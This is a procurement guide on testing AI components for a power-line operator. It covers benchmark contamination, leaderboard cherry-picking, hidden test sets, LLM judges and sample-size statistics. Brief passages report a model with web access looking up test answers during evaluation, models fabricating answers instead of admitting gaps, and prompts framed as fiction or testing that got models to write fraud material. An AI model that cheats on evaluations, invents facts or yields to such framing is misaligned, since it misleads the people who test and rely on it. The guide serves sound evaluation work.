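Contamination can inflate a score considerably. Suppose that 200 of the 500 work orders in the vendor's test were also in the model's training data, and that the assistant drafted all 200 correctly, along with 250 of the other 300. Its overall score is 90%, but its score on the other 300 is 83%, which is a better guide to how it will handle new orders. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which training a model on test questions raised its scores on six benchmarks by almost nine points on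 average, and a later round of ordinary training hid much of the evidence.

The image model's vendor could contaminate its own test by accident. If it photographs the same towers every year and splits the pictures at random into training and test sets, the same cracked insulator can appear in both. The operator should ask whether the vendor kept whole power lines or regions out of training.

A developer can check for contamination by searching the training data for test questions. The method in *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes overlapping 50-character pieces of each question and counts how many appear in the data. A question is "clean" if fewer than 20% of its pieces appear, "dirty" if at least 80% do, and "suspicious" otherwise. But *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier research showing that such filters often miss rephrased questions.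 It also describes a newer route to contamination, in which a model with web access looks up the questions and answers during the test.

Buyers rarely have the training data, so they have to infer contamination from the model's behavior. One popular test gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it can recite the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this test gives false alarms, using seven models and 60 recent competition problems as clean controls. When the models received 40% or 60% of the words and had to reproduce the rest exactly, the test gave no false alarms. With 80% of the words, it wrongly flagged 8.6% of cases. Many of these problems end with a short request like "Find m+n", so a model can guess the ending without having seen the problem.

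The recitation test can also miss contamination. Other researchers had found that one mathematics model could complete 54.6% of the problems in a well-known benchmark word for word. Anand tested a newer model, which its developer had built by further training that one, and found almost no sign of recall specific to the newer model. It may have lost the exact wording of the leaked problems but kept the benefit of training on them, though Anand didn't prove this. The assistant's vendor may have adapted someone else's model in the same way, so the operator couldn't learn much from a clean result.

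Other tests look for statistical traces. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tried three of these tests on 25 models, and they gave the right answer in only 201 of 335 cases (60%).

- LLM Dataset Inference checks whether the model finds the benchmark text more predictable than similar text it has never met. It raised false alarms when the two sets of text differed in some other way, such as difficulty.
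- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates the comparison text artificially. With benchmark-sized samples, the artificial text was so easy to tell from the real text that this swamped any trace of training.
- CoDeC puts another example from the same dataset in front of each question and checks whether the model becomes less confident, which can be a sign that it already knows the material. It gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that were in the training data and the parts that weren't.

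All three need the probabilities that the model assigns to words, and a vendor that runs the model on its own servers may not provide them.

A report of "no evidence of contamination" may only mean that the test was too weak to find any. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest contaminated share that a test is likely to detect:

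smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions checked, and e is the average difference in the detector's score between questions the model has met and questions it hasn't, measured in standard deviations. The constant allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. With 400 questions and e = 0.5, the result is about 25%, so a benchmark with 80 leaked questions out of 400 could easily pass. This figure is only a guide, because in the paper's own trials small sample sizes calculated from the formula were unreliable. A vendor that reports a clean result should at least state what share of leaked questions its test could have detected.

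The operator shouldn't spend much on these tests. Zarzecki and colleagues still consider open records of the training data's sources to be the most reliable evidence. If the vendor can't supply such records, work orders written after the model's training ended are a better check than these tests, and the operator has plenty of them.

### Choosing the best of many scores

A vendor can also get a flattering score by testing many versions and reporting the best one. Suppose the image model's vendor trains 20 versions, each of which would catch 90% of damaged insulators in the long run, and tests each on 200 photographs of damage. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best will score about 94% by luck. The vendor can truthfully report that figure, but the chosen version will still miss about one damaged insulator in ten.

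Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by having users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models.

To see how much luck affected scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Their interest might bias the wider criticism of the site, but it can't explain why two identical copies got different scores.

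A vendor can also train a model to suit a particular test without leaking any questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

The operator should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tested, on how many benchmarks, and whether it left out any results. Better still, the vendor can choose its version first and then score it once on photographs it hasn't used. In the example, that score would probably fall back to around 90%.

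### Scores that belong to a different product

The assistant's vendor may advertise a benchmark score that the model's developer published. Even if the score is right, it doesn't measure what the vendor's software does to the work orders. Suppose the model drafts 95% of complete work orders correctly, but the vendor's shortening step removes something essential from one order in ten. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 86% of the drafts will be correct.

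The model a vendor tested is sometimes different from the one it delivers. Singh and colleagues point out that the version on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard isn't guaranteed to match the one customers can use. The vendor should give the exact version names of the tested and delivered models, and the operator should treat any difference as a reason to discount the score.

Several vendors in the FactSheet study stressed that they only integrate other companies' models and that performance depends heavily on how the customer uses the product. That is fair, but it's also a reason for the vendor to measure the assembled product, which the model's developer cannot do.

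### Outside evidence

Third-party evidence avoids some of these problems, depending on who paid for it, what the assessor could examine, and whether the assessment covers the buyer's use.

Government institutes have the least financial connection to the vendor. According to GAO, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST plans to evaluate the security of AI systems with agencies and companies, and to develop methods others can use. An institute may get access that an ordinary customer wouldn't, particularly if the developer cooperates. Its published results could help the operator reject an assistant whose underlying model is unusually easy to hijack with planted instructions. They wouldn't cover the vendor's own software or the operator's work orders, and an institute is unlikely to test a small company's insulator model.

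Certificates are easier to get. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often rely on SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over things like data security, and on certificates against ISO standards. The vendor usually pays for these. The assessor looks at procedures and records, so a certificate is decent evidence that the vendor will take care of the operator's photographs, but it doesn't show how many cracked insulators the model misses. The researchers note that no comparable certificates exist for a model's behaviour or its suitability for a particular use. The operator should also check which products and dates a certificate covers, because it may predate the AI feature.

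Model developers may provide a new source of evidence. US officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. The auditors are to "monitor model safety", and the standards for the companies' controls are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

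The companies hire the auditors, so they will presumably also pay them and could replace one they find too strict. The audits' value will depend on whether the auditors can run their own tests on the models or only read the company's documents, and on whether customers can see the findings. If one of the six supplies the model inside the assistant, the operator should ask its vendor for the auditor's report, or at least a description of what the auditor examined. Even a thorough audit of the developer would not cover the vendor's part of the product, and the image model probably comes from a company outside the accord.

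The vendor may also offer a report from a private laboratory it has hired. This can be the most useful outside evidence if the laboratory tested the assembled product on realistic inputs. The operator should get the full report instead of the summary, and ask the laboratory whether the vendor chose the test cases or could have stopped publication. The operator should also ask the vendor to confirm in writing that it hasn't commissioned other reports on the same version, because a vendor can commission several reports and share only the best one.

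## Building the buyer's own hidden test set

The operator has years of its own inspection photographs and work orders, which no vendor or outside laboratory can match. It can turn some of them into a hidden test set and run every shortlisted component on the same cases.

There is little published guidance on how to build a hidden test set. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document on automated evaluations, but it does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST is developing a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests. The method was still a draft when the comment period ended in October.

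### Deciding what the test should measure

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what its makers say it measures. Suppose the operator takes its pictures of damaged insulators from repair crews' close-ups and its pictures of sound ones from routine drone flights. A model could then score almost 100% just by telling close-ups from drone pictures, and it would be useless on next year's drone flights.

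*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their test cases from data that was easy to get, and another 27% took some from such data. Only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity.

One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle awkward numbers. A test made of sharp, well-lit photographs has the same flaw. The review covers only academic benchmarks up to 2024, so it can't show whether companies' private tests are any better.

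Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently, though two benchmarks that both measure bias, for example, should put them in roughly the same order. The accuracy ranking on BBQ, a well-known bias test, was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report for a new commercial model.

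A buyer can't treat two tests as interchangeable just because they have the same name. Two research teams can reasonably mean different things by "bias", so their benchmarks can disagree without either being bad. Desai and colleagues also found cases where benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. The operator should therefore test the assistant by having it write drafts, since multiple-choice questions about maintenance might rank the bidders differently than drafting would.

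With only three bidders, the operator can't learn much from comparing rankings. It can examine the failures instead, as Bean and colleagues recommend. If most of the missed insulators are in blurred photographs, the test is largely measuring how well the model handles blur. That may be fine if a tenth of the real photographs are blurred, but not if someone filled the test set from a folder of rejected photographs.

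It also helps to write down the exact claim the test should support. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends deciding first whether the claim is about a criterion, roughly something testers can observe directly, or about an abstract construct. For example, "The model flags 95% of the insulators our engineers would replace" is about a criterion, while "The assistant is reliable" is about a construct, which the operator has to break down into things a planner can check in a draft.

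An overall score can hide the property that matters most to a buyer. If a contractor leaves the tower number out of a work order, the assistant should report the gap instead of making up a number. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something similar, how often a model guesses on factual questions it can't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although the model ranked second overall. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which scored nine points below Carbon on the overall index.

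The guessing rate can also mislead, because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gets about 6% of all questions wrong. A model that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gets about 7% wrong and leaves more than half unanswered. The operator should include work orders with missing details in its own test and count how many details the assistant invents.

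### What NIST AI 800-2 recommends

The closest thing to an official guide for testing the assistant is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The latest version appears to be the initial public draft of 30 January 2026, which NIST opened for comment until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. They are for technical staff who evaluate language models and AI agents, including staff at companies that deploy them, and don't cover image models.

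The draft has three parts, and Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, summarises the main advice:

1. **Objectives and benchmarks.** Evaluators should state what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should record whether each benchmark measures it directly or only serves as a proxy.
2. **Running the evaluation.** Evaluators should keep conditions comparable across models and close to real use, control the cost, and guard against cheating. Allowing internet access is a particularly important decision, because a model may look up the answers.
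3. **Analysis and reporting.** Evaluators should report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

The operator's private work orders aren't online, so the assistant can't look up their answers. But it could still leak the test by pasting part of a work order into a search engine. The operator should turn off web access during the test unless the assistant will have it once deployed.

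NIST cautions that automated benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less well for subjective tasks or those in which people take part. They are well suited to checking that a tower number is correct, but not to judging whether a crew would understand the draft or whether a tired planner would notice a mistake in it.

### Choosing the cases

The operator first lists its operating conditions from its records. For photographs, these include the insulator type, camera, weather, light, region and inspection contractor. For work orders, they include the language, the contractor, the length and whether someone has pasted in an email. Four insulator types, three cameras, four kinds of weather and five regions already make 240 combinations, and most are too rare to test separately. Merging them into a few groups that are likely to differ in error rate, or in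 how serious an error would be, makes more sense.

The results for a model that catches 95% of damage overall might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Group | Photographs a year | Damaged | Share of damage caught | Missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, inland, drone | 120,000 | 900 | 99% | 9 |
| Ceramic, inland, drone | 50,000 | 500 | 97% | 15 |
| Coastal lines, drone | 20,000 | 400 | 85% | 60 |
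| Any line, hand-held camera | 10,000 | 200 | 92% | 16 |
| All | 200,000 | 2,000 | 95% | 100 |

Coastal photographs make up a tenth of the total but 60% of the misses. An operator that saw only the bottom row might mistakenly stop inspecting them by hand.

The operator can draw the same number of damaged insulators from all four groups to get a usable catch rate for each, then combine the rates, weighting them by how much damage each group has in a year. Without weighting, the average would be 93%, because the small groups would count as much as the large ones.

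Within each group, the operator should pick photographs at random. If it asks engineers for good examples, it will get the ones they remember. It should also use only one photograph of each insulator, since ten pictures of the same crack provide little more information than one.

The archive's "damaged" folder contains only the damage that the present inspectors noticed, and photographs of damage they missed are filed under "sound". If the operator trusts these folders, it will count the model as wrong whenever it finds damage the inspectors missed, and will never learn that the model can do this. The operator therefore has to relabel the "sound" photographs it draws for the test set. It should also search outage reports and replacement records for insulators that turned out to be broken, then find the last photograph of each one taken before the discovery.

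Random sampling will turn up few of the rare cases where a mistake would do the most harm, so the operator has to add them deliberately. Examples are a hairline crack on the line to a hospital, or a work order that mentions a live neighbouring circuit only in its last sentence. If no photograph of a defect exists, staff can photograph a broken insulator mounted in the training yard, though the defect may be easier to detect in a staged picture than in a real one. The operator should report results for these cases separately, because mixing them into the main sample would distort the overall rate, and a good overall rate could hide a missed crack on the hospital line.

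### Agreeing on the right answers

At least two experts should label each case independently, using a written definition with example photographs. They should not see each other's labels or the model's answer, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen.

The operator then measures how often the labelers disagree. When damage is rare, a high overall agreement rate can hide frequent disagreement about which photographs show it. Suppose two engineers each label the same 1,000 photographs and each marks 20 as damaged, but only ten of these are the same photographs. They agree on 980 photographs, or 98%, but on only ten of the 30 that at least one of them marked as damaged.

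Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each engineer marks 2% of the photographs as damaged and 98% as sound. They would agree on 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08% of them by chance. They actually agree on 98%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

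Specialists with written instructions can disagree this much. Bean and colleagues had two reviewers assess each of 46 papers, and the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52 on a similar scale.

Low agreement usually means the definition is too vague. The engineers can discuss the disputed photographs, amend the definition and label a fresh batch. A third expert can settle the remaining disputes, but it is better to have a crew inspect the insulator itself. Some cases will stay borderline, and the operator should score those separately, because it would be unfair to fail a vendor over a photograph that the operator's own engineers can't agree on.

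Wrong labels also limit the score that any model can reach. If 3% of the photographs labelled as damaged actually show sound insulators, a perfect model would appear to catch only 97% of the damage. With an acceptance threshold of 95%, the operator's labelling errors would use up more than half of the misses the vendor is allowed.

### Keeping the set hidden and recording a baseline

The operator can give every bidder a small labeled practice set and keep the main set on a system that few people can open. It should log each run, because a vendor that gets a score after every adjustment can gradually tune its model to the hidden cases. It should also check who already has the photographs. The inspection contractor has copies of every photograph it took, which is a problem if it also sells AI or works closely with a bidder.

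A neutral party could hold the data instead. In July 2026, NIST set out its AI Technology Evaluation programme, in which organisations supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST tests models without releasing the data (NIST, 2026). The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and vendor participation is voluntary. The arrangement is promising, but the operator can't count on it for a purchase this year.

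Before testing any bidder, the operator should run its current method on the same cases. If its engineers now catch 90% of damaged insulators, they miss 200 a year, and a model that catches 95% would cut that to 100. If they catch 97%, they miss 60, and relying on the same model would add 40 misses a year. The engineers who set this baseline can't be the ones who labelled the photographs, because their answers would tend to match their own labels. The operator should mix the test photographs into the engineers' ordinary work, since people look harder when they know they're being tested.

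The baseline for the assistant is a set of requests that planners wrote by hand, with the time each one took and the details the planners left out. Planners forget safety notes too, and the operator may not know how often.

Neither baseline shows how staff and component will perform together. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy fellow's memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, urges the US Defense Department to measure this separately. It describes test pilots who often overrode an autonomous air-combat program too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Engineers might likewise dismiss correct flags on damage they can't see at first glance.

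### How a balanced test set hides false alarms

A random sample of 1,000 photographs would contain only about ten damaged insulators, so the operator has good reason to add more. Many test sets end up with equal numbers of damaged and sound insulators. This does no harm if the operator corrects for the changed proportion afterwards.

Suppose a bidder's model catches 95% of damaged insulators and correctly passes 95% of sound ones:

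| | Test set, half damaged | A year in service, 1% damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| True alarms | 475 | 1,900 |
| Missed damage | 25 | 100 |
| False alarms | 25 | 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 95% | 16% |

The model performs equally well in both columns, and only the base rate differs. In service, engineers would have to dismiss about 40 false alarms each working day.

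The balanced test also makes bidders look more alike than they are. The model described earlier catches the same 95% but wrongly flags only 2% of sound insulators. On the balanced set, 98% of its flags would be correct, compared with 95% for this model. In service, it would give the engineers half as many flags to check, and the share of correct flags would be twice as high.

The operator should therefore measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then combine them using its own base rate:

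share of alarms that are real = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

Here c is the share of damage caught, f is the share of sound insulators wrongly flagged, and b is the base rate. The engineers can also use the formula to set a limit on f. If they want at least half of the alarms to be real, and c is 95% and b is 1%, f can be at most about 0.96%. The operator could put that figure in the contract.

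The correction works only if the defect-free photographs in the test are typical of those in service. If the operator has filled that half of the test with photographs of bird droppings and awkward shadows, the test will overestimate the number of false alarms.

### A test that cost $2.50 to run

*Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) presents a small test for Nigerian financial companies that use language models to detect fraud. The public AI safety benchmarks it examines contain no Nigerian bank alerts, so scores on them don't show whether a model can tell a real alert from a scam.

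Their set had 150 messages: 66 safe, 26 suspicious and 58 scams. They ran six commercial models with no added instructions, with general safety instructions, and with instructions that named Nigerian institutions and explained how to classify messages. With no added instructions, two models flagged more than 80% of the legitimate messages, and a third missed every scam. With the Nigeria-specific instructions, the best model, Grok 3 Mini, wrongly flagged six of the 66 safe messages and missed two of the 58 scams.

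The base rate of scams also affects what share of alarms are right. Excluding the suspicious messages, as the researchers did when they calculated error rates, about 90% of Grok's alarms were right. If only 1% of the messages at a real company were scams, about 10% of its alarms would be right.

The researchers also used 160 prompts, some presented as fiction or internal testing, to try to get the models to write fraud material. Mistral Small produced harmful text for 99.4% of the prompts with no added instructions and 3.1% with the general safety instructions. Those instructions did not help with Qwen 2.5 7B, which went from 85.0% to 86.3%. A buyer therefore has to test a model with the instructions it will have in service.

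All 5,580 responses cost less than $2.50 in fees. That doesn't include the time people spent writing the messages, labelling them and scoring the answers, which would be the main expense for the network operator as well. If two engineers each spend a minute on each of 2,000 photographs, that alone takes 67 hours of their combined time.

The study has limits. The researchers modelled the safe messages on real bank formats but didn't collect any from users, and they wrote everything in English, although Nigerian scammers also use Pidgin. The second expert reviewed the first one's labels instead of labelling independently. The review led to 24 corrections, but without independent labels the researchers couldn't measure agreement between the experts. One person scored all the fraud material. With 66 safe messages, each one moves the false-alarm rate by 1.5 percentage points, so small differences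 between models mean little. Still, the test was good enough to rule out a model that flags four safe messages in five.

### Scoring the assistant's drafts

Scoring the image model is simple once the labels exist. Drafts of maintenance requests are harder to score, because two good drafts of the same request may have hardly a sentence in common. The operator therefore needs a rubric listing what a correct draft must contain and what would make it fail. For each work order, two planners write down the fault, the location, the priority and every safety note. A draft fails if it omits any of these or invents something, even if it reads well.

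A program can check parts of a draft, such as whether the tower number matches the work order, whether the circuit exists in the equipment register and whether any required field is empty. These checks cost almost nothing and always give the same answer. They can be too strict, for instance if the program looks for "tower 14" and the draft has "T14". They can also be too lenient. A program that only looks for the circuit's name would pass both "Isolate circuit B before starting" and "circuit B does not need isolating".

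A second language model can judge the rest. The operator gives it the work order, the rubric and the draft, and asks about one item at a time, such as whether the draft includes the instruction to isolate circuit B. The judge's answers are easier to check if it has to quote the relevant words. The judge should preferably use a different underlying model from the assistant, since two copies of the same model may misread the same sentence.

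A judge makes mistakes too, and the operator has to measure them. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to screen articles for their review and checked its decisions against human labels on 50 of them. It got an F1 score of 84%, which falls when a model selects irrelevant articles or misses relevant ones. Experts then read everything it selected, but nobody read what it rejected, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed relevant articles this way.

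Instructions can greatly change a judge's error rate. In the Nigerian study, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 82% of the legitimate messages when it had no instructions, 39% when it had the general ones and 48% when it had the detailed Nigerian ones. The operator therefore can't assume that a longer rubric makes a better judge, although sorting messages is different from judging drafts and current models are much stronger than this one.

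Suppose planners check a sample and find that the judge accepts 99% of correct drafts but also 50% of faulty ones, mostly because it overlooks missing safety notes. If 80% of an assistant's drafts are correct, the judge will report about 89%. If a rival gets 90% right, the judge will report about 94%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to five. The operator can correct the reported figure:

true share correct = (reported share − b) / (a − b)

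Here a is the share of correct drafts that the judge accepts, and b is the share of faulty drafts that it accepts. For the first assistant, (0.892 − 0.50) / (0.99 − 0.50) gives 80%. The correction is accurate only if the estimates of a and b are. Both values may differ between assistants that make different kinds of mistakes.

Estimating b takes many faulty drafts, and a decent assistant may not produce enough. The operator can make some by deleting the safety note from 100 correct drafts, then count how many the judge still accepts. Natural mistakes may be subtler than deleted notes, so planners should also read a random sample of the drafts the judge accepted. If the judge accepts many drafts without safety notes, planners should check for the note themselves in every draft and leave the rest of the rubric to the judge.

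## How many test cases are enough

Suppose the image model catches all 20 damaged insulators in a small test. A model that misses one in ten would do the same about 12% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the model is better than that. The operator can calculate how many cases it needs and should fix the number before the test. If it keeps adding cases until it likes the score, it will probably stop at a score that is high by chance.

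### A test that allows no misses

Let p be the miss rate that the operator wants to rule out. A model with exactly that miss rate catches one damaged insulator with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the cases are a random sample and unrelated to one another. The operator wants this probability to be no higher than α, the risk it will accept of passing such a model:

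(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

With α at 5%, usually called 95% confidence, the formula gives these numbers:

| Miss rate to rule out | Damaged insulators, all caught | Photographs to draw at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | about 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 299,500 |

A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the miss rate, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3.

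The numbers in the right-hand column are so large because only 1% of the photographs show damage. Labelling 5,900 photographs takes 197 hours of work if two engineers each spend a minute on every photograph. The repair records can supply damaged insulators more quickly, if those insulators are typical. Neither method can supply enough for the last row, because the whole network produces only about 2,000 photographs of damage a year. False alarms are much easier to measure, because the same 5,900 photographs include about 5,840 sound insulators.

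The 95% is how often the test rejects a model that misses 5% of damage, so about five out of 100 such models would pass. A model that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be good, because that also depends on what the bidders submit. If they submit only bad models, every model that passes will be bad.

### Bad models that pass and good models that fail

The 59-case test protects the operator from accepting a bad model, but it often rejects good ones. A model that misses only 2% of damage, well inside the 5% limit, would get through 59 cases without a miss only 30% of the time (0.98⁵⁹). When that model fails, the operator would lose a good product, and the vendor would have good reason to demand a retest.

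Allowing a few misses helps, if the operator also adds cases. The chance of passing a test of n cases with up to c misses is the sum, for k from 0 to c, of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases the model misses. With 124 cases and two misses allowed, a model that misses 5% still has only a 5% chance of passing, but a model that misses 2% now has a 55% chance.

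| True miss rate | 59 cases, no misses | 124 cases, up to 2 misses | 336 cases, up to 10 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 87% | over 99% |
| 2% | 30% | 55% | 92% |
| 3% | 17% | 28% | 57% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Each column traces a curve that quality engineers call the operating characteristic. It plots the chance of passing against the true failure rate, starting at 100% for a perfect model and falling as the model gets worse. A perfect test's curve would stay at 100% up to the limit and then drop straight to zero. Real curves fall more gradually, but adding cases makes them steeper. The operator can choose a test by fixing two points on the curve. For example, the 336-case test meets the requirement that a model missing 5% should pass at most 5% of the time and one missing 2% should pass at least 90% of the time.

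The sample contract terms given earlier require the model to catch at least 95% of the damage in the operator's test set, which allows ten misses in 200 damaged insulators. A model that misses 5% in the long run would pass this test 58% of the time, and one that misses 7% would pass 17% of the time. To be 95% confident that the long-run miss rate is below 5%, the operator can allow only four misses in 200, which means a test score of at least 98%. A vendor that reads "95%" in the contract and then fails with 97% will feel cheated, so the contract should state the number of test cases and the number of misses allowed.

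### Related cases and small groups

The formulas assume that each case is a fresh piece of evidence. Photographs from one drone flight share the same light, camera settings and often the same make of insulator, so a model that misses one crack is more likely to miss the next. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent cases that a sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

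Here m is the number of cases from each flight, and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the operator takes its 124 damaged insulators from 31 flights, four from each, and r is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 50 independent cases, which is too few even for the test that allows no misses.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on language-model benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error was about three times as large after accounting for the grouping. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, DROP's questions gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the error grew by only 10%. Nobody can tell in advance how much grouping will matter for insulators.

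Miller's correction estimates the overlap from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a model gets everything right, the calculated error is zero, even after five cases, so the correction doesn't help. For a test that allows few or no misses, it's safer to use only one damaged insulator from each flight.

Testing each group of photographs separately requires more cases. If the operator wants to rule out a 5% miss rate in each of its four groups, the no-miss test takes 236 damaged insulators instead of 59. A good model is also more likely to fail at least one of four tests than a single test. A model that misses 2% in every group would pass all four 124-case tests only 9% of the time, and all four 336-case tests 72% of the time. Hand-held cameras record only about 200 damaged insulators a year, too few for the 336-case test. The operator could pool two years of photographs, merge that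 group with a similar one, or accept a weaker result and keep inspecting those photographs by hand.

### Several drafts of the same work order

The assistant's score depends partly on which work orders the operator picked and partly on chance differences between drafts of the same order. Drafting each order more than once reduces only the second source of variation. In Miller's illustration, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, and answering each question K times multiplies the variance of the score by (1 + 2/K) / 3. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

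The operator's main constraint is the planner's time. Judging 400 drafts takes equally long whether they come from 400 work orders or from 100 orders with four drafts each. Under Miller's assumption, the variance is twice as high with 100 orders, so adding new orders is better than adding drafts per order if the operator only wants an average.

Repeating test cases shows whether the assistant is consistent. Suppose two assistants each get 90% of drafts right. One always fails on the same tenth of the orders, perhaps those with a pasted email, so the planners can handle these themselves. The other fails on any order one time in ten, so the planners have to check every draft equally carefully. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a set of language models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and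 on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their scores varied more between table questions. Researchers at Princeton University, who studied 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, told NIST that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

The job-search company Indeed (2026) recommends running each input three or five times if the budget allows, then bootstrapping. In bootstrapping, a program draws inputs at random from the test, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of an input together, then recalculates the score. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple tests and would calculate the error directly from each question's average score. Either method is acceptable, because both treat 1,200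 drafts of 400 work orders as 400 cases, not 1,200.

Miller advises testers not to reduce the variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, because that changes what is being tested. In one of the paper's examples, a model that is right two thirds of the time at its normal temperature scores three quarters with the randomness switched off.

### Comparing two bidders on the same cases

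Suppose two bidders' models process the same 500 photographs of damage. Model A misses 25 and Model B misses 40, a gap of three percentage points. If the operator treats the two results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from just below zero to about six points, so the models might be equally good.

The operator can learn more by comparing the models photograph by photograph. Suppose both missed the same 20 insulators, A alone missed another five, and B alone missed another 20. The shared misses have no bearing on which model is better. Miller's paired method takes the difference between the two scores on each case and calculates the standard error from those differences:

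standard error = √(variance of the differences / n)

The interval for the gap now runs from about 1.1 to 4.9 points, which rules out a tie. The operator gets this extra precision without running more tests, as long as it gives every bidder the same cases and keeps the result for each case.

The same variance determines how many cases a comparison needs:

n = 7.85 × v / d²

Here v is the variance of the differences and d is the smallest gap worth detecting. The constant allows a 5% chance of seeing a gap where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In the operator's example v is about 0.049, so detecting a three-point gap takes about 430 damaged insulators. Miller's example uses a v of 1/9 and needs about 969 questions, so Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That example seems to contain a slip, because the stated correlation of 0.5 between the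 models' scores gives a v of 1/12, which would require only about 730 questions. Since v affects the number of test cases this much, the operator should estimate it from a pilot test.

Few published evaluations do this. Miller noted in 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests. In January 2026 NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". Its February report on statistical models, whose intended readers include procurers, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on that population. The buyer needs the figure for the wider population, because it already knows the answers to its test photographs and is buying the model to use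 on future ones.

NIST's report also recommends mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. NIST tried them on 22 language models and often got narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions. An operator without a statistician can skip mixed models, provided it counts related cases properly and compares bidders on the same photographs.

### When the vendor tries again

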